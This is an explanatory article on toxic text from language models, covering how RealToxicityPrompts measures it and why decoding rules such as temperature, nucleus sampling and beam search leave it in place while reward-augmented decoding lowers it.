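# Toxic output from text generators, and why decoding methods need separate safeguards such as alignment

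## What is toxic output, and why do text generators produce it?

Toxic output is text from a language model that is rude, disrespectful or hateful enough to make readers leave a conversation. Common examples are insults, slurs and abuse of people for their religion, race or sexuality. Researchers began measuring it systematically around 2020, soon after models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 became fluent enough to write convincing paragraphs. Those models sometimes completed ordinary sentences with obscenity or abuse. The behaviour comes from the text they learned from and the way software turns their predictions into words, not from deliberate programming.

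### From a prompt to a sentence

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them (about 50,000 in GPT-2). When a user enters a prompt, the software splits it into tokens and feeds them to a neural network. The network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token i with logit z_i, the probability is

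p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1.

At this point the network has produced only a long list of probabilities. A decoding method is the rule for picking one token from the list. The software adds that token to the end of the prompt, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats these steps until it reaches a length limit or the model produces an end marker.

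Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and only four tokens have a real chance: "hot" at 0.50, "cold" at 0.30, "delicious" at 0.15 and "garbage" at 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks "hot". Plain sampling draws a token according to these probabilities, so "garbage" turns up about one time in twenty. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts probability toward "hot" and cuts "garbage" to under 1%, while raising it to 2 evens out the probabilities and lifts "garbage" to 12%.

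Truncation sampling removes unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 leaves "hot" and "cold". Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p sampling sets its cutoff as a fraction of the top token's probability, so a fraction of 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.10 and removes "garbage" again.

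### Base models and aligned models

The probabilities come from training. Developers show the network an enormous amount of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the token is polite, so if the training text has an insult at some position, giving the insult more probability there reduces the penalty.

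A model with only this training is called a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers turn it into an assistant through alignment, which is further training to make its replies fit stated human preferences or principles. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless, and many have since borrowed this definition. The two best-known alignment methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), both use people's comparisons of better and worse replies. The chat assistants that the public uses are aligned models, but most of the classic toxicity figures come from base models.

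### What counts as toxic

The standard definition in this research comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public page of Perspective API, a free service that scores text. The page defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". The service also separately scores insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity.

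Toxicity is different from hate speech and from harmful text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that hate speech targets people for protected characteristics, whereas toxicity covers rudeness in general, and that many studies measure one and draw conclusions about the other. Harmful text is a much wider class than toxic text. Askell and colleagues' definition of "harmless" rules out offensive language, but also help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Polite, well-organised bomb-making instructions would be very harmful but not toxic. Developers now test for many kinds of harmful output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm, the planning of violent attacks, fraud, and attempts to extract biological or hacking assistance, and a model could fail most of them without using rude language.

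Researchers need scores for hundreds of thousands of texts, too many for people to read, so they use a classifier. Perspective API takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained the classifier on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Researchers usually treat the score as the probability that readers would find the text toxic, an interpretation Hartmann and colleagues dispute, and count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Perspective API has been the standard tool since 2017, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.

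Decoding methods usually involve chance, and one continuation is little evidence about a prompt, so researchers sample several, most often 25, and report two numbers. Here, s_ij is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and N is the number of prompts.

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j s_ij

Toxicity probability = (1/N) × (number of prompts with max_j s_ij ≥ 0.5)

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Both depend on the most toxic continuation for each prompt. If a prompt has 24 continuations that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.7, its mean score is only 0.12, but it contributes 0.7 to the average in the first measure and counts as a prompt with toxic output in the second. Both measures also tend to rise with the number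 of continuations sampled per prompt, so results from 10 and 25 continuations are not comparable.

### The founding study

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) made both measures standard and introduced the dataset that most later work on the subject uses. The researchers took an open collection of about 8 million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to and scored its sentences with Perspective API. They selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in total. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. Roughly 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not.

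Five text generators then continued every prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. All were base models, and two of the five were the same model, Salesforce's CTRL, in different settings. CTRL accepts a control token that sets the kind of text it writes, and the team used one setting for general web text and another for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
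|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web setting | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

As expected, toxic prompts led to toxic text. More surprisingly, about half of the non-toxic prompts also produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

Some of this is a product of how the team chose the sentences. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the team deliberately oversampled them, and half of the whole sentences scored 0.5 or more. Since only about 22,000 prompts were toxic, at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the clean first halves of toxic sentences. The figures are therefore not rates for everyday writing. One of the team's own examples is a prompt that ends "I'm starting to think she's full". It contains no rude word, but anyone who knows English can guess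 that "of" and a swearword are likely to follow, and a model trained on web text can predict the same words. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation (0.9 or higher) from each of the five generators. Many of these prompts were already toxic. The others tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the first part of a stock phrase, as in the example above.

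### How a small risk becomes a large number

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that GPT-2 wrote toxic text half the time. Suppose every continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.974 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.52. The chance of at least one toxic continuation is then

1 − (1 − 0.026)^25 ≈ 0.48

so a generator that is clean more than 97% of the time is enough to produce the headline figure.

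The same toxicity probability can reflect quite different risks, because real rates differ between prompts. If half of the prompts never lead to anything toxic, and each continuation of the other half has a 12% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is again 48%, but the average continuation is now toxic 6% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the risk is uneven across prompts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran the smallest GPT-2 on part of the same dataset with the same sampling settings, but drew only one continuation per prompt. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that risk, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be around 66%, but Gehman and colleagues measured 48%. The gap would be explained if the risk were concentrated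 in a minority of prompts, although the two teams used different subsets of prompts and different versions of the scorer.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, measured how often individual prompts led to toxic text. They ran each of the first 1,000 prompts in the dataset 100 times through two newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B, and used a different toxicity classifier. Most prompts never produced toxic text. One prompt, a fragment about a "band of merry Trump-", produced it 27 times in 100 with Llama and 3 times in 100 with OLMo. Small changes in wording also mattered. Blanking out one word in a prompt about the Confederate flag reduced Llama's toxic continuations from 9 in 100 to none.

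The acceptable rate of toxic output depends on the use. *GLaM* (2021), a Google report on a large language model, calls even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 a serious problem for an application. At that rate, an autocomplete service that shows a million suggestions a day would show 10,000 toxic ones.

### Toxic text in the training data

Gehman and colleagues also had the models generate text without a prompt, from only a start-of-text marker. They generated 10,000 passages per model and estimated the highest toxicity score to expect in a batch of a given size. This expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 passages for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 passages for most of them. No user had steered the models towards abuse, which suggests that the toxicity came from their training text.

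The differences between the models are consistent with this. GPT-1 reached high toxicity scores fastest. It was trained on a collection of books, and 9.1% of a sample of 100,000 sentences from that collection scored as toxic. Without prompts, CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was clearly the least toxic. With prompts, it lost most of that advantage, with a toxicity probability of 0.44 compared with 0.48 for GPT-2 (see the table). A calm register therefore gives limited protection when the prompt leads toward toxic text.

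The team then scored the web text itself. They found that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, compared with 2.1% in the open replica that supplied the prompts, even though OpenAI had already filtered GPT-2's corpus with a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities. By matching documents that appeared in both collections, the team traced at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents to links on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 to links on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

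A correlation between corpora and models is suggestive at best, since GPT-1 and GPT-2 differ in more than their training data. An experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. The team trained GPT-2 further on some 150,000 of the most toxic web documents, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77. The same amount of further training on the least toxic documents lowered it from 0.48 to 0.23. Training text therefore has a large effect on toxicity, but even the lower probability was still far from zero on the same non-toxic prompts.

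Developers still train text generators on text from the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI filters this material for quality and safety, but the summary gives no figure for the toxic text that remains.

### Does a bigger model behave better?

Toxic output can increase as models become larger and more capable. In 2021 Askell and colleagues tested base models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from the dataset, again with 25 continuations each. With no countermeasure, the average toxicity score rose steadily with model size on both kinds of prompt. Most continuations scored either very low or very high, and the share scoring high grew with model size. When the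 team put 14 sample conversations with a polite assistant before the prompt, along with a request for a non-toxic completion, the scores fell, and on toxic prompts they fell most for the largest models.

That steady rise needs some qualification. Askell and colleagues used an open-source classifier instead of Perspective API, though the two tools agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.83). The two standard measures also rose much less smoothly than the average score. Gehman and colleagues had seen almost no difference in toxicity between two sizes of GPT-2. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models, found that larger models answered toxic prompts with more toxic text, though the increase levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Their unprompted text stayed low in toxicity at every size. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) suggests that size may affect toxicity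 only among models of the same family.

The Gopher result suggests that the rise, at least on toxic prompts, may happen because larger models are better at matching a prompt's tone. Base models seem to match it more closely than human writers do. *GLaM* reports that the toxicity of its model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, whereas in the human originals, the second half of a sentence became slightly less toxic as the first half became more toxic. Better prediction is not enough by itself to prevent toxic output.

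### Old base models and today's assistants

These figures describe old base models. GPT-1, GPT-2, CTRL and the original GPT-3 date from 2018 to 2020, so a toxicity probability of 0.5 should not be taken as typical of current chat assistants. Alignment makes a large difference. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity figure fell from 20.33% to 2.58% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.67% to 4.67% for Mistral 7B. The study is small, and its percentages are averages of scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.44 to 0.60 in the table above, but they show a clear drop in toxicity after tuning.

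The tuned models did much worse on toxic prompts, at 62.79% for Llama and 79.26% for Mistral, compared with nearly 100% for their base versions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure for another group of instruction-tuned models. Their expected toxicity averaged 17.72% on 1,200 toxic prompts from the dataset under a neutral standing instruction, and still averaged 13.46% when the instruction explicitly forbade toxic content.

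## Why does a decoding method that improves fluency or fidelity leave toxic text in place?

A decoding method can act only on the quantities in its formula. For most methods this is token probability, and a few also measure repetition or coherence, but none of these quantities measures toxicity. Such a method may still make text less toxic, because insults are often improbable words. After a hostile prompt, though, an insult can be the most probable word, and the same method then keeps it or makes it more frequent.

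### What the common rules calculate

Temperature reshapes the whole list of probabilities. The softmax formula given earlier used logits. Written with the model's ordinary probabilities p_i, it becomes

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At temperature T = 0.5, the decoding rule squares every probability before rescaling, and at T = 2 it takes square roots. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the rule turns into greedy decoding as T approaches 0 and makes every token equally likely as T grows without bound.

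Truncation rules choose a set S of tokens to keep, give every other token a probability of zero and scale up the survivors:

q_i = p_i / P(S) if token i is in S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total probability of the tokens in S. Top-k, nucleus (top-p) and min-p sampling differ only in how they choose S. Top-k fixes the size of S at k, nucleus sampling takes the smallest set with P(S) ≥ p, and min-p takes every token with p_i ≥ m × max_j p_j, where m is a chosen fraction.

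Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to deal with what they named the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens that each get a little probability from the model. Any one of them is rare, but together they turn up often enough to derail a long text. Nucleus sampling usually keeps between one and a thousand tokens, fewer when the model is more confident.

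Beam search looks for a probable sequence instead of a probable next token. It keeps a fixed number b of partial continuations, extends each with every possible next token, adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and keeps the b continuations with the highest totals. Suppose a model gives "so" a probability of 0.40 and "a" a probability of 0.35 after "You are". Many words could follow "so", the most likely at 0.20, but one stock insult follows "a" with probability 0.90. Greedy decoding picks "so" and ends with a phrase of probability 0.08. Beam search with b = 2 keeps both openings and returns "a" plus the insult, which has a probability of about 0.32.

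Contrastive decoding uses two models. In the form given by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, the new probabilities are

q = softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z⁺ holds the logits of a strong model, z⁻ those of a weak one, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. A token gains if the strong model favours it more than the weak model does. The idea is that dull and repetitive continuations appeal to weak models too, so subtracting their preferences should leave better text. The same formula can reduce toxicity if z⁻ comes from a model trained on toxic text, but then the toxicity signal comes from that model and not from the formula.

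### Why the meaning of a word makes no difference

None of these formulas depends on which word each probability belongs to. If an insult and a polite word swapped probabilities, every rule above would still keep the same positions in the list and scale their probabilities by the same amounts, even though the text would come out ruder or more polite.

This makes it possible to work out exactly when a rule lowers toxicity. Let t be the share of the next-token probability that belongs to toxic tokens. Truncation lowers t if and only if the toxic share among the removed tokens is higher than the toxic share among the kept ones. For temperature, write β = 1/T, so that a higher β means a lower temperature. Then

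dt/dβ = t(1 − t) × (mean log p of toxic tokens − mean log p of other tokens)

with both means weighted by the current probabilities. The right-hand side is the covariance between being toxic and log p. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces toxicity when toxic tokens are on average less probable than the others, and increases it when they are more probable. Nothing in the rule determines which case applies. That depends on the model and the prompt.

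The calculation overstates how well truncation rules remove toxicity because it treats toxicity as a property of single tokens. People can write abuse entirely in ordinary words, which leaves no rude token for a rule to remove.

### A hostile prompt and a harmless one

In two invented examples, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. After a hostile prompt, it assigns 0.40 to an insult, 0.30 and 0.20 to two neutral words, 0.06 to a slur and 0.04 to a nonsense token. After a harmless prompt, it assigns 0.50, 0.30 and 0.12 to three neutral words, 0.05 to an insult and 0.03 to a nonsense token.

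| Setting | Toxic share, hostile prompt | Toxic share, harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling, T = 1 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| T = 2 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |

On the harmless prompt, every setting that favours probable tokens helps. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps the three neutral words, whose probabilities add up to 0.92, and removes the insult and the nonsense.

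On the hostile prompt, the same setting removes the slur and the nonsense. The total toxic share falls by less than two percentage points, because the insult remains and gains part of the removed tokens' probability, rising from 0.40 to 0.44. Lowering the temperature makes toxic output more likely, and greedy decoding returns the insult every time. In the formula above, the mean log p on the hostile prompt is −1.16 for the toxic tokens and −1.50 for the others. On the harmless prompt, the means are −3.00 for the toxic tokens and −1.12 for the others.

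The protection on the harmless prompt is also easily lost. With p = 0.95, the three neutral words no longer reach the threshold, so the insult stays in the set and its probability rises slightly, to 0.052. Combining temperature and truncation can also keep the insult in the set. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that users who raise the temperature usually add truncation to avoid drawing from the enlarged tail. But if the software applies T = 2 first and then top-p at 0.9, the flattened list needs four tokens to reach 0.9, and the fourth is the insult, now at 0.12.

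Contrastive decoding can also increase toxicity on the hostile prompt. Suppose the weak model is worse at predicting the abuse and assigns probabilities of 0.20 to the insult, 0.04 to the slur, 0.35 and 0.25 to the neutral words, and 0.16 to the nonsense. With α = 1, each token's new probability is proportional to the square of its strong-model probability divided by its weak-model probability. The toxic share rises from 0.46 to 0.68. If the weak model overpredicted insults, the toxic share would fall instead.

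### Fluent text can be toxic

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. On the hostile prompt, the insult has a perplexity of 2.5, while the neutral words have 3.3 and 5. Lower perplexity counts as more fluent, so the insult is the most fluent continuation by this measure.

Holtzman and colleagues argue against aiming for the lowest perplexity, because the most probable long texts are bland and repetitive. They generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large and looked for the settings that brought the perplexity of generated text closest to that of human text. Nucleus sampling came closest. Matching human perplexity is a better standard for natural prose, but it doesn't measure politeness, because an insult and a compliment can be equally predictable.

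Another weakness of searching for highly probable text is that the most probable output can be bad even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) explains this weakness in maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which chooses the single most probable output. An open-ended request has many good answers, so each has a tiny probability. A bad answer that always takes the same form doesn't split its probability this way, so it can be more probable than any one good answer. In the paper's experiments, the most probable reply from the base model LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions.

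The experiments concern empty and repeated output, but the same arithmetic applies to insults. Suppose a model answering a harmless question assigns a 1% probability to one stock insult and spreads the other 99% evenly over 1,000 polite replies. Each polite reply has a probability of about 0.1%, so the insult is about ten times as probable as any of them. Ordinary sampling returns the insult about once in a hundred tries, while an exact search for the most probable reply returns it every time. If the 1% were spread evenly over thousands of different insults, the search would return a polite reply, and only sampling would produce insults.

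### Fidelity to the model's own probabilities

Some decoding methods aim only to make a model faster without changing its output. In speculative decoding, the main example, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. According to Wang and colleagues, the sampling version leaves the large model's distribution unaltered.

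Let p be the large model's distribution and d the draft model's. The software accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/d(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − d(x)). Acceptance produces x with probability min(p(x), d(x)), and replacement adds the remaining p(x) − min(p(x), d(x)), so the total probability of x is p(x).

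A polite draft model doesn't make the output less toxic, because the method reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly. For the same hostile prompt, a polite draft model might give the insult a probability of 0.10, the neutral words 0.50 and 0.35, the slur 0.01 and the nonsense 0.04. The software accepts 65% of its proposals. In the other 35% of cases, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, which are the insult and the slur. This adds 0.30 to the insult's probability and 0.05 to the slur's, bringing them to 0.40 and 0.06, the same as in the large model.

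### Fidelity to human writing

A more ambitious aim is to make generated text resemble what people write. DAEMON, which Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, developed, does this for several properties at once. Let p be the model's distribution over whole texts and f_1 to f_K a set of measurements on a text. DAEMON seeks the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while giving each measurement the same average as in human text:

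minimise KL(q ‖ p), subject to E_q[f_k] = E_human[f_k] for every k

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution has a simple form,

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−Σ_k μ_k f_k(x))

where the weights μ_k are whatever numbers make the averages match. The team fits them once, on a small set of human texts. To write a continuation, the software samples 25 candidates from the model, weights each by the exponential term and draws one of them.

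The team used nine measurements. Six count repeated phrases or tokens over different spans, and the others measure coherence with the prompt, diversity of wording and the amount of information per word. DAEMON's scores were close to those of human text. On Wikipedia prompts with GPT-2 XL, it scored 62.5 for coherence and 22.8 for information, compared with 62.3 and 23.2 for human text, and 57.3 and 17.3 for nucleus sampling. Human judges preferred DAEMON's fluency in 54% of comparisons with nucleus sampling, and preferred nucleus sampling's in 33%.

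None of the nine measurements concerns toxicity. If two continuations have the same nine values, the exponential term is the same for both, and DAEMON leaves their relative odds as the model had them. It therefore doesn't penalize a coherent, varied and informative text for being insulting. Ji and colleagues also prove that the ideal solution gives some probability to every text that the human distribution can produce, which includes abuse because people write it. They present this guarantee as a strength because it lets them calculate perplexity on human text, and they show that the perplexity improves.

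Adding toxicity as a tenth measurement would be of limited help, because the method would then match the average toxicity of human writing. A model that was already less toxic than the human sample would have to become more toxic. An upper limit on toxicity would make more sense, but it requires replacing the method's equality constraint with an inequality, which Ji and colleagues leave for future work.

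### Fidelity to a source document

In translation and summarisation, fidelity means keeping to the source text. Holtzman and colleagues call such tasks directed generation, because the input tightly limits what a good output can be. If the input is abusive, an accurate translation is abusive too. A polite version would misreport what the speaker said, which matters to a court interpreter or a journalist. A summary may also need to quote abuse, but a decoding method has no way to separate a necessary quotation from gratuitous abuse that could be left out.

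Copying raises the standard scores in either case. ROUGE, a common score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. If a ten-word reference contains a slur, a summary that omits only the slur recovers just 90% of the reference's words.

Decoding methods can make a model rely more on its source document. Wang and colleagues describe context-aware decoding, which contrasts the model's probabilities with and without the document to favour words that the document supports. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.30 when the model has the document and 0.02 when it doesn't. The method raises the insult's probability further because the document made it more likely, just as it usefully does for names and dates.

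### What happened when researchers changed only the settings

The fullest experiment on toxicity is in *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022). They varied the temperature, k, p and the number of beams for two base models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL. To represent ordinary use, they chose 5,000 prompts from a collection of story ideas, such as a request for a happy story about a dog. To represent the extreme case, they chose the 5,000 most toxic prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset. The models generated up to 200 tokens per prompt, and the researchers averaged the Perspective API scores of the continuations.

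On the story prompts, toxicity rose with k and with temperature. It stayed flat as p increased, until p reached about 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL. Xu and colleagues conclude that toxic tokens mostly sit in the least probable 10% or 20% of the distribution. The trends reversed on the toxic prompts, which they attribute to toxic tokens having moved to the head of the distribution. Beam search made toxicity much worse on these prompts, especially with more beams. The two invented examples show the same pattern. However, the team inferred the position of the toxic tokens from the scores of finished texts rather than locating them directly.

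The size of the effects matters as much as their direction. For GPT-2 Large, the paper gives these averages:

| Top-k setting | Mean toxicity, story prompts | Mean toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.216 | 0.492 |
| k = 20 | 0.206 | 0.480 |
| k = 40 | 0.209 | 0.470 |

Quadrupling k changed the score by about 0.01 on story prompts and 0.02 on toxic ones. Switching from story to toxic prompts changed it by more than 0.26. Most of the score's rise with k on story prompts must therefore occur outside this range, which covers the commonly used values of k.

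Xu and colleagues also compared the output with GPT-2's training text, which had an average toxicity score of only 0.133. They suggest that the model amplifies toxicity because its token probabilities are flatter than the word frequencies in the training text, so sampling draws from the tail too often. This can explain only part of the difference, because the story continuations still scored 0.216 at k = 10, where the rule has removed nearly the whole tail. The comparison is also uneven, since fiction about gods hunting other gods may score higher than the average web page even when a person writes it. The team concluded that tuning the settings could not reduce toxicity to an acceptable level, and then designed a detoxification method.

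In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness in Open-Ended Language Generation*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave two base models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, prompts that mention a social group, such as "The man worked as". They counted how many of the resulting sentences had negative sentiment or showed negative regard, meaning that they presented the group as badly thought of. These measures are close to toxicity but not the same. The models wrote 100 sentences per prompt at each of 25 settings of p, k and temperature.

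Negative content rose with diversity, with a correlation across settings above 0.83 on one set of prompts and above 0.90 on the other. Some changes were large. Raising GPT-2's temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, for example, increased the share of sentences with negative regard for women from 15.6% to 28.1%. Higher values of p also produced a larger percentage of negative words.

Lowering p reduced negative content but did not remove it. With GPT-Neo, 37.6% of the sentences about atheists and 14.2% of those about Christians showed negative regard at the lowest values of p, compared with 45.5% and 34.9% at the highest. Lowering p also widened the gap between groups, because it cut negative content most for the groups that had the least of it. Negative content persists at low p because, for some groups, negative words are already among the model's most probable ones. In one of the paper's examples,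 GPT-2 completed a prompt about a woman's job with "social worker" at p = 0.8 and "prostitute" at p = 0.2.

The team also paid people to rate the quality of the text. Seven of the twelve correlations between quality and negative content run from −0.60 to −0.88, so in those cases the settings that people rated higher tended to produce less negative text. The other five are weak enough to be chance, and the team reports no correlation between the two. The seven stronger results are a reason to take the case for careful settings seriously, but they don't show that readers' ratings reflect how safe the text is, because lowering the temperature can both improve quality and reduce negative content for separate reasons.

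The decoding method has a smaller effect on toxicity in later chat models. In 2023 researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,200 of the most toxic prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset, using both greedy decoding and sampling from the full distribution, with four different sets of instructions. For the same model and instructions, the two methods' toxicity scores never differed by more than 0.03. Under greedy decoding, changing the instructions raised the score from 0.15 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.88 for GPT-4. Greedy decoding was slightly more toxic in six of the eight comparisons and less toxic in one, as expected if toxic words are already among the model's most likely next words.

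### How far careful settings help

Decoding arguably helps more in practice than this section has so far suggested, because most people don't type hostile prompts. If sensible settings lower toxicity on ordinary prompts, they protect most users with no extra effort, and they also improve the prose. For creative writing, Xu and colleagues recommend p between 0.8 and 0.9, or k between 20 and 40. Comparing their results with those of Holtzman and colleagues, they found that these ranges keep text close to human writing while avoiding both repetition and the extra toxicity that comes from sampling unlikely words.

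Truncation can help more than the probabilities for a single token suggest, because a text is sampled over many steps. Suppose the tail that truncation removes holds 5% of the probability at each step. Full sampling then draws at least one tail token in 64% of 20-token continuations and in almost every 200-token one. Each of these tokens becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. Holtzman and colleagues observed that unlikely tokens make it harder for a model to return to normal text, and abusive tokens may have a similar effect. An insult drawn at the fifth token makes a harmless context hostile, and further insults become more probable. Truncation can prevent those later insults by excluding the first one.

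A developer running a base model therefore has good reason to avoid full sampling at high temperatures. But the classic toxicity figures were measured with this precaution already in place. Gehman and colleagues' figure of 0.48 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts came from nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, which is within the recommended range. Many of those prompts were the clean halves of toxic sentences, so a rude word was likely to follow. No value of p separates such prompts from harmless ones, because nucleus sampling uses only the probabilities of words, which don't indicate whether a word is rude.

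Greedy decoding, the extreme case, doesn't solve this either. It would remove improbable insults, but it would always choose an insult that was the most probable next word. It also produces the repetition that led researchers to abandon it for open-ended writing. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 60.9% of the four-word phrases in GPT-2 XL's greedy Wikipedia continuations were repeats, compared with 0.48% in human text.

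### What the developers of decoding methods say

Developers of decoding methods do not generally present them as safeguards. Wang and colleagues write that the field has traditionally concentrated on text quality. By 2026 its scope had widened, and their survey covers methods designed to reduce toxicity, improve truthfulness or resist attempts to bypass safety training. It lists privacy, bias and copyright among the neglected aims. The newer methods add a signal about the property they are meant to control, which can come from a classifier, a second model or a contrasting prompt. The ordinary sampling rules are still in use and have no such signal.

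Ji and colleagues say their framework should cover "human value" in future, and suggest that decoding could then complement training methods such as RLHF. Another method penalises words that would repeat earlier phrases. Its developers warn that its output may be offensive or toxic, and tell users to take other precautions, such as running a toxicity detector on the finished text. The warning applies even though the method beat several rivals in human comparisons of quality.

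Yoshida and colleagues' technique searches for the most probable output that has a chosen attribute. With it, they obtained useful answers from LLaMA-7B without any fine-tuning, but they point out in their ethics statement that such a model has had no RLHF to prevent toxic outputs. Better decoding can thus make a base model useful enough to deploy without the training that would have made it safer. The attributes in their experiments were output length and a general quality score. To use the same search against toxicity, a developer would have to supply a classifier that recognises it.

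## Can a decoding method be made to avoid toxic text?

A decoding method can avoid most toxic text if it has a way to detect it. Researchers have added detection using lists of banned words, classifiers, extra language models and measurements of the generator's internal activity. The best of these methods reduce the share of non-toxic prompts that lead to toxic text by more than 90%. They also make generation somewhat slower and the text somewhat less fluent, and they work only while the software that applies them is running.

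### Adding a toxicity signal

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trace most methods that re-weight token probabilities to Bayes' rule:

p(text | non-toxic) ∝ p(text) × p(non-toxic | text)

The first factor on the right is the language model's ordinary probability for the text. The second is the toxicity signal, the chance that the text is non-toxic. During generation, the software applies the rule one token at a time. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text will be non-toxic if that token comes next, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

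The table applies this to the invented hostile prompt from the previous section, with invented values for the signal.

| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of non-toxic text | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Neutral word A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.530 |
| Neutral word B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.353 |
| Slur | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
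| Nonsense | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.075 |

The toxic share falls from 0.46 to 0.04, whereas nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 lowered it only to 0.44. The whole change comes from the signal, which is each token's chance of leading to non-toxic text. If that chance were the same for every token, the new probabilities would equal the old ones.

The nonsense token's probability nearly doubles because gibberish is rarely toxic. Re-weighting can therefore make text less fluent, which is why many methods first truncate the list to the more likely tokens. But if only toxic tokens remain after truncation, re-weighting can only change which toxic token is chosen.

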